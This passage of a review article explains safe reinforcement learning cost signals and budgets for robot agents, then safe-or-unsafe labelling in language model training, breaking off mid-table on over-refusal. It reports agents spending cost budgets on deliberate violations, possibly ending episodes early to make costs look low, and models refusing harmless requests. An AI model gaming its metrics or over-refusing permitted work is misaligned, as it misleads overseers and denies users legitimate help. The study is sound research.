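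The CMDP does not require this, because the cost can depend on everything in the state. A designer could lower the cut-off to 0.5 m/s within two metres of a person. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) study a version of the problem in which the limit changes from step to step, and consider it more useful than a fixed limit when obstacles move.

### Rare bad episodes

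The penalty weight responds only to the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, so with a budget of 25 the penalty weight would fall, exactly as it would for a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode.

The robot with two routes is a more worrying case because its bad episodes are part of the optimal policy. A quarter of its episodes cost 100, four times the budget. With a single budget, the best policy can be a mixture of two fixed policies, one of which may be far over budget on its own.

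Brief but severe events are even harder to learn about. Under a binary cost, a fatal crash that lasts one step costs 1, so one crash in 1,000 episodes adds 0.001 to the average cost per episode. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car speeding on a motorway. Speeding gets the car to its destination sooner and only rarely leads to a catastrophe on a slippery road. The paper notes that an agent learning from samples needs many more of them when failures are rare. At one crash per 1,000 episodes, a batch of 100 episodes would contain no crash about 90 percent of the time, and the agent would see only the benefit of speeding.

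### Do equal sums of cost mean equal risk?

How much these problems matter depends on whether Ray and colleagues are right to assume that equal sums of cost typically mean equal risk.

The assumption is exactly true if every unsafe step carries the same expected harm and those harms add up. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, 25 unsafe steps mean 0.0025 expected injuries, whether they come in a row or in 25 separate episodes. The average is then the right thing to limit, and the policy with ten bad episodes in 100 is no worse than the steady one.

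*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a suitable limit on summed yes-or-no costs also limits the chance of any violation. If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.05, no more than 5 percent of episodes can contain one. But a low chance of violation does not guarantee a low average sum. A policy with 100 unsafe steps in 1 percent of its episodes, and none in the rest, averages one per episode. A budget of 1 or more guarantees no limit on the chance of a violation, so an agent can meet a budget of 25 and still do something unsafe in every episode.

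The assumption fails when unsafe steps differ in severity. In the speed example, B has a cost of 100 and A has a cost of 25, but B does only about a tenth as much harm. The assumption also fails when one unsafe step changes the danger of the next. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) draw two paths that cross the same forbidden zone and have similar total costs. The longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is eight on one path and three on the other. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones, and propose measuring the longest run.

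Adding a cost at every step of contact assumes that harm grows with time. This seems right for a robot resting on someone's foot, but a vase breaks at the first touch, and each further step spent pushing the pieces adds cost without adding harm. Toxicology rules that multiply concentration by time similarly assume that harm grows with the length of exposure.

Ray and colleagues say only that equal total costs "typically" mean equal risk, and they concede that a training run with wild swings in cost is worse than a steady run with the same total. But the assumption fits poorly with their case for having a budget. If equal totals mean equal risk, cutting the cost from 25 to 0 removes as much risk as cutting it from 50 to 25. Yet their argument that safety has a saturation point implies that cuts below the budget make no meaningful difference. Both claims can be true only if the risk at 25 is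 negligible, and a simulator that does not model injury cannot show whether it is.

### Why an agent may still keep its distance

So far we have assumed that the robot controls its speed perfectly, but real robots do not. Many methods train a "cost critic", which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as an estimate of the total future cost from each state. Although the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off, the expected future cost rises gradually as the robot approaches it, because a robot near the cut-off is more likely to cross it by accident.

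Suppose the delivery robot's speed on each step misses its target by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. If the robot aims for 2 m/s, it breaks the limit on half its steps and incurs a cost of 500. Aiming for 1.8 m/s cuts the cost to about 23. Under the policy that covers the most distance within the budget, the robot aims for about 1.76 m/s, breaks the limit by accident on eight or nine steps, and uses the rest of the budget for 16 or 17 deliberate sprints at 6 m/s.

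The agent therefore learns to keep a margin below the threshold, but it still has no reason to hold back once it is over. The size of the margin depends on the robot's precision and how heavily cost is penalized, not on how dangerous a near miss is. If the robot's error were ten times smaller, the margin would shrink from 0.24 to about 0.03 m/s.

Designers can also penalise closeness to a hazard directly. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cost for a car merging onto a motorway depends on its distance from the nearest vehicle, because collisions are too rare in short simulations to reveal much about safety. *AutoCost* (2023) tests a cost that penalises every step that brings the agent closer to the nearest hazard. This is very conservative, since it penalises an approach even from the far side of the room.

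### Limits on the worst episodes and on single steps

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. Tetteh and Fleming estimate it by running 100 episodes and averaging the ten with the highest costs. Their example policy has a mean cost of 10 but a CVaR of 100. A CVaR limit of 25 would reject that policy, because clean episodes don't offset the bad ones in this average.

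A stricter rule, the almost-sure constraint, requires every episode to stay within the budget with probability 1. To follow it, an agent must track the cost it has already incurred. *SCPO* (2023) illustrates this with a ten-step episode and a maximum cost of 5. The agent can take costly actions until it reaches the maximum and must then avoid them for the rest of the episode. Two agents in the same place may therefore behave differently if only one has budget left.

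Neither rule changes the result for the two delivery robots. Agent A drives the same way in every episode, so its worst episodes have the same cost as its average ones, 25.

A per-state constraint applies the limit to each step separately. As *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out, lower cost at one step then cannot offset excess cost at another. With a binary cost, this amounts to a budget of zero, so the robot has to stay at or below 2 m/s throughout. With a graded cost, the constraint limits how severe the violation at each step can be. For example, a limit of 1 on v² − 4 caps the speed at 2.24 m/s.

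| Constraint | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average binary cost of at most 25 | Pass | Fail |
| Average binary cost of at most 25 in the worst tenth of episodes | Pass | Fail |
| Binary cost of at most 25 in every episode | Pass | Fail |
| No step above 2 m/s | Fail | Fail |
| No step with a graded cost above 1 | Fail | Pass |

Wachi and colleagues argue for step-by-step limits in settings such as planetary exploration, where a single violation could end the mission and staying safe on average is not enough. Under such limits, the agent may reach a state with no permitted action, for instance when the limit is 0.1 and every available action costs 0.5. Their method assumes that the agent can make an emergency stop before then, and it penalises the action that made the stop necessary. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in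 the air.

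## What have experiments found when agents are trained on these signals?

In theory, an agent that gains from unsafe steps uses its whole budget. Trained agents do this in some tasks, but in others they exceed the budget or hardly move. It takes some care to work out whether the cost signal or the training method is responsible.

Ray and colleagues trained the first agents on Safety Gym, using five methods. Two of them, PPO and its older relative TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), ignored cost. Two more were Lagrangian versions of these. The fifth, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), calculates a new penalty at every update, using an approximation of how the update will change the cost. The team trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and the four-legged Doggo for 100 million, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

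The table gives averages over the 18 tasks with hazards, as percentages of PPO's result. The excess is the part of the cost above the budget of 25.

| Method | Return | Excess over budget | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

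The Lagrangian agents came close to meeting the budget but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept 78 percent of the return but exceeded the budget on nearly every task. This surprised Ray and colleagues, because the paper that introduced CPO had found it better at enforcing constraints than a Lagrangian method. They attribute the result to errors in CPO's approximations and infer that the new tasks are harder than the old ones.

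Results varied widely around these averages. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 51 percent of PPO's return on Level 1 and 15 percent on the more crowded Level 2. It kept 57 percent with the Point robot, 37 percent with the Car and 5 percent with Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian earned no return with Doggo, although PPO without a constraint trained the same robot to walk well. Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand and warn that none of these results shows the best a method can do.

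### Spending the budget or standing still

Ji and colleagues later tested PPO and eight methods that account for cost. The table shows the return and the average cost per episode in three of their tasks, again with a budget of 25. In PointGoal1, the Point robot drives across a floor with some hazards. In AntGoal2 and DoggoGoal2, four-legged robots have to cross a much more crowded floor. PID-Lagrangian is Stooke and colleagues' method for damping swings in the penalty.

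| Method | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 cost | AntGoal2 return | AntGoal2 cost | DoggoGoal2 return | DoggoGoal2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 | 86.14 | 165.60 | 42.04 | 123.30 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.46 | 37.62 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 8.15 | 26.31 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.99 | 22.87 | 4.44 | 13.45 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| RCPO | 13.90 | 24.66 | 6.27 | 54.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
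| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 | 0.85 | 4.60 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| PCPO | 18.79 | 20.48 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| CUP | 11.99 | 18.15 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.28 | 3.33 |
| FOCOPS | 14.77 | 32.95 | 0.08 | 1.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The PointGoal1 results look roughly as the theory predicts. Six of the eight constrained methods ended within 7 of the budget, and the other two, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, exceeded it by more than that. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed under the budget and kept 72 percent of PPO's return.

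In DoggoGoal2, seven of the eight constrained agents had a perfect safety record and a return below 0.1. A robot that earns 0.06, compared with PPO's 42, has made almost no progress towards the goal. The benchmark ranks safe agents by return, so the best constrained agent in DoggoGoal2 is CUP's, which earned less than 1 percent of PPO's return. Most of the AntGoal2 results look similar, although RCPO incurred twice the permitted cost and earned 7 percent of PPO's return.

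A likely explanation for the robots that stand still is that a legged robot runs into hazards while it is learning to walk. Standing still is the quickest way to stop the penalties, but it gives the robot little practice at walking. On the less crowded DoggoGoal1, CPO found a useful policy, with 30 percent of PPO's return at a cost of 12.4. The cost signal and budget cannot fully explain why the robots stand still. At a cost of 0, the Lagrangian penalty should keep falling until the agent uses some of its budget or has no more reward to gain, and these agents were still far from the optimum.

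Wheeled robots also had difficulty. In CarGoal2, where a wheeled robot crosses a crowded floor, robots trained with constrained methods reached few goals, and none of these methods achieved more than 12 percent of PPO's return. Their costs still ranged from 17 to 126.

Agents did better on the speed tasks, where they did useful work while keeping their costs well below the budget. With PPO-Lagrangian, HalfCheetah incurred no cost and kept 43 percent of PPO's return, while Ant incurred a cost of 5 and kept 55 percent. Averaged over the six speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98 percent and return by 45 percent relative to PPO. One would expect to lose about half the return when the speed limit is half the robot's top speed.

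These agents had little to gain from using the rest of the 25 steps they were allowed above the speed limit. Running at double the limit for 25 steps in 1,000 adds only about 2.5 percent to the distance covered. CUP's ant used 23.6 of its 25 allowed steps and earned just 2 percent more reward than PPO-Lagrangian's. Training noise can easily obscure an incentive that small. The published tables also would not reveal an agent that sprinted like the delivery robot in the earlier example, because they count the steps above the limit but do not record the speed.

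### Separating the signal from the algorithm

Ji and colleagues checked their code against older libraries by training agents on the same tasks with the same cost and budget, so any difference in the results comes from the training. In PointGoal1, their version of PPO-Lagrangian earned 47 percent of PPO's return at 1.50 times the budget. OpenAI's earlier version was both safer and more productive, earning 66 percent at 0.77 times the budget. The gap was even larger for FOCOPS on a button task with the Car, where Ji and colleagues' version earned 4 percent of PPO's return at 1.21 times the budget and the original code earned 53 percent at 6 times the budget.

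Tomilin and colleagues found that changing a single setting, PPO's "clip" value, could have a similar effect. This value limits how far the policy can change in one update. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three constrained methods on CRAX's Push task from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. The costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and FOCOPS stayed close to the budget under most of the settings the researchers tried.

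This is the best evidence that the budget largely determines how much cost a competent agent ends up with, while the algorithm and its tuning determine how much of the task the agent completes at that cost. The low returns in Safety Gym therefore probably reflect the methods of 2019 more than how much return an agent must give up to avoid hazards. In one CRAX episode on the easiest Goal level, an agent trained with CRPO steered around most of the danger zones and still reached 31 goals, while an agent trained with PPO drove straight through them and reached 33.

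Tomilin and colleagues ran each of their eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 settings. For each method, the table shows the number of settings in which it stayed below a cost of 25 and the number in which it "won" by earning the highest reward of any safe method.

| Method | Safe, Level 1 (of 8) | Safe, Level 2 (of 8) | Safe, Level 3 (of 8) | Wins (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
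| PPO | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| CRPO | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of the 24 settings but won only two, both at Level 1. P3O won the most settings but exceeded the budget in seven. Subtracting the cost directly from the reward (second row) kept agents within budget in seven of the eight easiest settings but only two of the eight hardest. This supports the objection that Ray and colleagues raised to fixed penalties, since a penalty that works in one setting can be far too low in another.

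CRAX includes both binary and graded costs, but its tasks also differ in robot, reward and hazards, so comparing them cannot show which kind of cost works better. The small number of training runs also makes the results of these experiments less certain. On CRAX's easiest level, the 95 percent confidence interval was about ±40 percent of the average score with three seeds and ±22 percent with five. Ray and colleagues used three seeds, so small differences on a single task may well be due to chance, though their averages over 18 tasks are less noisy.

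### How long each violation lasts

Eckel and colleagues consider one long violation worse than a few brief ones, so they measure expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, take the highest value in each batch of episodes, and then average the worst batches in each third of training. A score of 0.5 means that in bad episodes the agent spent about half its time in a single violation.

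The experiments tested five methods on seven tasks, with three seeds each. Three tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium. The other four were levels of Circle2D, a small task in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. A corridor on the far side leads to the best permitted position, and the higher levels add dead ends that can lead the agent to stop early. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the budget is 5.

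The table compares EMCC in the last third of training with two older measures. SAC learns partly from stored experience. SAC-LB adds a barrier that penalises cost more steeply as it nears the budget, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

| Task and budget | Method | Cost rate during training | EMCC, last third | Final cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D Level 3, budget 5 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.19 | 9.00 |
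| Circle2D Level 3, budget 5 | CPO | 0.11 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| Circle2D Level 3, budget 5 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Circle2D Level 3, budget 5 | SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| PointCircle1, budget 25 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.58 | 74.73 |
| PointCircle1, budget 25 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.21 | 182.40 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate in Circle2D, but WCSAC's longest violations lasted more than twice as long. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely, a difference the cost rate does not show. Their conclusion is fair for training, but it is misleading if the final policy matters more, because CPO's final agent exceeded the cost budget and WCSAC's had almost no cost.

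TRPO-Lagrangian, the clearest example of this weakness, had the lowest score in the table because it drove straight through the forbidden circle by the shortest route. Nine unsafe steps in a row out of 50 give a score of 0.18, however deep into the circle they go. Eckel and colleagues recognise this and recommend reading the score alongside the cost curve. A low, steady score with a steady cost above the budget suggests that the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe route.

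In PointCircle1, the agent with the higher cost again gets the better score. SAC-Lagrangian ended with seven times the permitted cost, but incurred it in shorter bursts. Part of the gap in scores may arise because the score is calculated from the worst episode in each batch. TRPO-Lagrangian had 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lagrangian had one, and the worst of 20 episodes will usually be worse than a single episode.

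The measure is more useful when episodes vary in length. In the hopper speed task, an episode can end early, and cost then stops accumulating. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower average cost than SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter. When Eckel and colleagues divided cost by episode length, TRPO-Lagrangian scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB. They warn that agents might learn to end episodes early, which would make their total cost look low.

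### Costs for getting close

Other researchers have changed the signal itself. *AutoCost*, a paper by three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, found that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both continued to enter hazards in Safety Gym even when the budget was lowered to zero. The researchers then tried budgets below zero, which no agent can meet. With a budget of −1, CPO stopped entering hazards but lost much of its reward, because its updates now depended only on the cost. PPO-Lagrangian's behavior hardly changed.

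They also tried several costs based on the distance to the nearest hazard. Two of these allow an unusually direct comparison between a graded and a binary signal. The graded cost is the distance by which each step brings the robot closer to the hazard. The binary cost is 1 for any step that brings it closer. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with both, but its reward was satisfactory with the graded cost and severely reduced with the binary one. CPO reached zero violations and lost reward with both.

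A plausible reason for PPO-Lagrangian's result is that the binary version penalises a robot ten times as much for approaching a hazard in ten small steps as for covering the same distance in one. The comparison is flawed, however, because the binary formula as written also penalises a robot at every step where its distance from the hazard stays the same, even if it is standing still. Both versions also score how the robot approaches a hazard, not how much harm it does once inside.

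Since none of their hand-made costs worked well with both methods, the researchers searched for a better one automatically. Their program started with 50 small neural networks, each with 41 parameters, that turned the robot's distance readings into an extra cost. It trained a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each network, kept the 10% of networks that led to the fewest true violations, and changed them at random to produce the next generation. Once enough networks reached zero violations, it chose among those by reward.

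When the winning network's cost was added to the original one, both methods reached zero violations in the training task and in three others with different goals or obstacles. Both also reached zero with the Car. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, but CPO learned nothing useful with or without the extra cost. The safer agents generally earned less reward.

A map of the extra cost shows that it is highest in a band around each hazard, which is why the agents learned to leave a margin. A wide margin set by hand also eliminated violations, but it lost much more reward. The agents avoided the hazards but never met their new, stricter budget of zero, because they still passed through the outer band.

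*AutoCost* is sometimes hard to interpret as evidence against binary costs. Its main text describes the usual cost as an indicator, but its appendix defines the cost of a round hazard as how far the robot has entered it. Only the pillars have a cost of 1 for contact. The experiment therefore shows that a warning zone around a hazard is useful, but it doesn't show whether a graded cost inside the hazard helps.

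### A bonus for staying under budget

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) addresses the budget instead of the cost of each step. The paper objects that most penalty methods, such as P3O, act only after an agent has exceeded its budget. An agent just under the limit then has no incentive to stay there, and training becomes unstable as the penalty switches on and off.

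Their method, IP3O, replaces that switch with a smooth curve. If x is the estimated cost minus the budget, the penalty is

x when x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) when x < 0

multiplied by a constant weight. Below the budget the penalty is negative, so it works as a bonus, and α sets the largest bonus available. With α at 0.5, an agent one unit under budget already receives 86 percent of the maximum. It gains almost nothing by going further, which is deliberate. Hazra and colleagues worried that an agent with an ever-growing bonus for safety would never attempt the task.

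IP3O stayed within a budget of 25 on four speed tasks with α at 0.5. FOCOPS and PCPO earned more reward with the ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded the budget. Hazra and colleagues lowered α to 0.1 on the Goal and Button tasks, and the agents earned more reward but often exceeded the budget. On a third set of tasks, they raised α to 1.0, and the agents violated the constraint less than those trained with any other method but earned slightly less reward. When the researchers varied the budget on two Goal tasks, the agents adapted to each one.

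The bonus clearly affects how close agents come to the limit, but choosing a different α for each set of tasks makes it harder to tell how much better the method is than others. The bonus also leaves the cost of each step unchanged. An agent with a total cost of 24 instead of 26 has learned to commit slightly fewer violations, but the remaining ones could still be the most severe.

### One penalty large enough to matter

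In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) dropped the separate cost and the budget. Their agent receives a single large penalty in its reward when it enters an unsafe state, and the episode ends there. The size of such a penalty is hard to choose, which led Ray and colleagues to separate cost from reward. ROSARL calculates the size from the task.

A small example shows why the size of the penalty matters. An agent loses 1 point for each step, and the episode ends when it reaches either a safe goal two steps away or an unsafe state one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state replaces that step's loss and is also 1 point, the agent does better by going there, because it loses 1 point instead of 2. The safe route is better only if the penalty exceeds 2 points.

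Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty above a certain threshold makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. The threshold rises with the time an episode can take and the gap between the best and worst rewards for a step, and it also rises as the agent's control over the outcome weakens. Those quantities are hard to measure directly, so the agent estimates the penalty during training from the highest and lowest total rewards it expects to receive. In a simple grid with lava, the learned penalty grew as the researchers made the agent's movements less reliable.

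They then tested the method on a harder version of Safety Gym's PointGoal1, in which touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. They compared it with TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO over ten seeds, and gave the two constrained methods a budget of zero, the best setting they had found. Agents trained with these three methods learned to pursue reward in short episodes that often ended in a collision. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less often. It took wide detours around the hazards and still reached its goals, but earned less reward.

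In this version of the task, an episode ends as soon as a violation occurs, so a yes-or-no signal loses information about the violation's severity but not about the number or length of violations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues treat every unsafe state as equally and maximally bad, which makes their agents very cautious. They acknowledge that a robot should distinguish between breaking a vase and hitting a baby, and suggest giving different harms different fractions of the full penalty, but they did not test this.

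## How do safe-or-unsafe labels shape what language models refuse?

No instrument can check whether text is harmful in the way a simulator can check whether a robot is inside a circle. Developers of language models therefore ask human raters, or a classifier trained on raters' decisions, to mark each answer safe or unsafe. Training penalises answers marked unsafe, and a safety test reports the share of such answers as the model's score. The cut-off between safe and unsafe is a judgement, and it affects both which harmful answers the model learns to avoid and which harmless requests it learns to refuse.

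### Toxicity scores cut at 0.5

Around 2020, researchers often measured harmful text as "toxicity" using Perspective API, a tool that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments. Its developers define toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The tool gives each text a score between 0 and 1. In the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, a model continues each of 100,000 English prompts 25 times. If at least one continuation scores above 0.5, the benchmark counts the model as having produced toxic text for that prompt.

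*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that the score is a probability. A text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it isn't necessarily more severe. An obvious mild insult could therefore score higher than a veiled threat. Unlike the robot's speed limit, which discards information about severity, this score never contained any.

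Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and tried to make it less toxic. One approach was to remove training documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity, which left 85, 57 or 22 percent of the documents. Another was to filter the output by generating up to four continuations and returning the first that scored below 0.01 on a separate classifier, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The table shows how often the model produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts.

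| Version of the model | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87% | 44% |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 63% | 28% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| Output filtered | 31% | 5% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 and output filtered | 8% | 1% |

Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but they disagreed with many of the remaining high scores. After the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false positives. Among the continuations from the model with the strictest data filter, 30 percent of those scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". By that stage, lowering the score further may have meant removing mostly harmless text.

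The filtering also made the model worse at predicting text about some groups. Researchers measure this with the loss, which is higher when predictions are worse. The original model had almost the same loss on text about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for text about female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. Welbl and colleagues warn that even a small gap in loss doesn't rule out bias. They show mathematically that an output filter could reject every text that mentions a female actor and barely change the average loss.

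Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same problem in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text badly. A method that steers the model away from text a classifier considers toxic raised perplexity on harmless tweets by a factor of 2.1 for those in white-aligned English and 4.3 for those that mentioned a minority identity. When they increased the strength of another method, perplexity on African-American English rose from about three times the figure for white-aligned English to almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

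Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labels. Raters who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity. A stricter cut-off then applies the same mistake to more text. The researchers also removed comments that between 10 and 50 percent of raters considered toxic, so their classifiers learned nothing from many of the disputed cases.

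Researchers have since turned to classifiers that judge a question and its answer together, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) compared several classifiers on their own data in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Perspective flagged 11 percent of the unsafe pairs, and Llama Guard 2 flagged 87 percent. Perspective was built to detect rudeness, so it will miss polite answers about harms such as cybercrime and drugs, which the test covered.

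### A budget for harmful answers

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that earn a high reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost separate from the reward, making the problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Five of its eight authors also worked on Safety-Gymnasium.

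Their raters first labelled each answer, marking it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Raters agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

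The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, C. If raters consider answer a more harmful than answer b, training minimises

−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s(a)·C(a)) − log σ(s(b)·C(b))

Here s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The term with C(a) − C(b) pushes the cost of the worse answer above the cost of the better one. The terms with s push the costs of harmful answers above zero and the costs of harmless ones below it, so zero is the cut-off.

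The labels are binary, but the resulting cost is graded. It still doesn't quite measure severity. The gap between two answers' costs predicts how often raters would pick the higher-cost answer as more harmful (about 88 percent of the time for a gap of 2), but not how much more harmful it is. Raters also compare only answers to the same prompt, so they never directly weigh a bomb recipe against an insult.

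Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

R is the reward, and d is a number the designer chooses. This d is on the opposite side of the formula from the d in the robot's formula, so a larger d makes the rule stricter, and the limit on average cost is −d.

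These costs can be negative, unlike those in Safety Gym, so safe answers can cancel out harmful ones. If half of a chatbot's answers have a cost of +1 and half have a cost of −1, the average is zero, which meets the constraint when d is zero. Raising d helps, but a chatbot can still meet the constraint while giving a few very harmful answers if the costs of its other answers are low enough.

Training uses the Lagrangian method to adjust λ, the weight on cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that handle images, gives the update as

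ln λ(new) = ln λ + α·λ·J

where J is the estimated excess cost and α is a small constant. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and J is 0.5, the weight rises by about 5 percent. If J is −0.5, it falls by about 5 percent. Because the rule changes the logarithm of λ, the weight can shrink but never reaches zero, unlike the robot's penalty in the version by Stooke and colleagues.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with prompts designed to make it misbehave and added the successful ones to the training set. The share of answers that raters marked harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and raters found the final model more helpful. By the third round, training mostly preserved the safety the model had already reached, as one would expect once a model is within its limit on harm.

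The team also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable weight. When they replaced the cost model with a safe-or-unsafe classifier, harmlessness improved much less. This suggests that the rankings contained useful information that the yes-or-no labels lacked, though the classifier result comes from a single experiment. GPT-4 judged both sets of comparisons.

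*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that change the constraint on average cost. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so it can account for rare but very harmful answers.

### Severity labels

The 2.45 percent figure doesn't show whether the remaining harmful answers were rude jokes or instructions for an attack. For their 2024 dataset, Ji, Hong and colleagues, who include several of the people behind Safe RLHF, labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe and also gave the unsafe ones a severity level.

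| Level | Typical harm | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Brief, small effects on individuals | None from outside |
| Moderate | Usually illegal, with severe harm to individuals or limited harm to groups | Government or professional help |
| Severe | Widespread, lasting harm, often to groups | National or international resources |

They write that safety "is not simply a binary opposition", and they used the severity levels to train a moderation model, which could let a company respond differently to minor and severe problems. The model separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93 percent accuracy but was worse at judging severity, correctly identifying 47 percent of minor cases, 85 percent of moderate ones and 64 percent of severe ones.

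The levels did not change the sign used in reinforcement learning. The new cost model still used s = +1 for any harmful answer, so a minor insult and a severe threat to public health had the same label. Rankings may have given the worse answers higher costs, though. When people graded answers on a finer safety scale, the cost model's scores followed their grades fairly closely, and a score of zero fell near the line people drew between safe and unsafe. But the budget applied only to the average.

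### When a model refuses too much

A chatbot that refuses every request gives no unsafe answers, but it is as useless as the robots that avoided every hazard by barely moving. A more common problem is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, measures the share of harmless questions that a model refuses when they contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. It also includes harmful questions, to check that a model hasn't simply stopped refusing. OR-Bench applies the same measure on a much larger scale, using language models to generate harmless prompts that look harmful. Stanford's *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 models on five tests, including XSTest.

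An ordinary safety classifier cannot measure over-refusal properly, because a polite refusal of a harmless question also counts as safe text. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) therefore scores XSTest by searching answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I am unable to". When the researchers tried Llama Guard 3 instead, it usually detected less over-refusal in the fine-tuned models they studied. Phrase searches can still miss refusals that use words not on the list.

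Recent models do well on the older over-refusal tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 5,914 harmless prompts from over-refusal benchmarks and 1,750 other prompts. It describes the classic over-refusal sets as "close to saturated", meaning that they leave little room to tell the models apart.

But over-refusal is still common in specialised subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biology requests that range from legitimate research to higher-risk work. The table shows the combined responses of all the models.

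| Response | Share |
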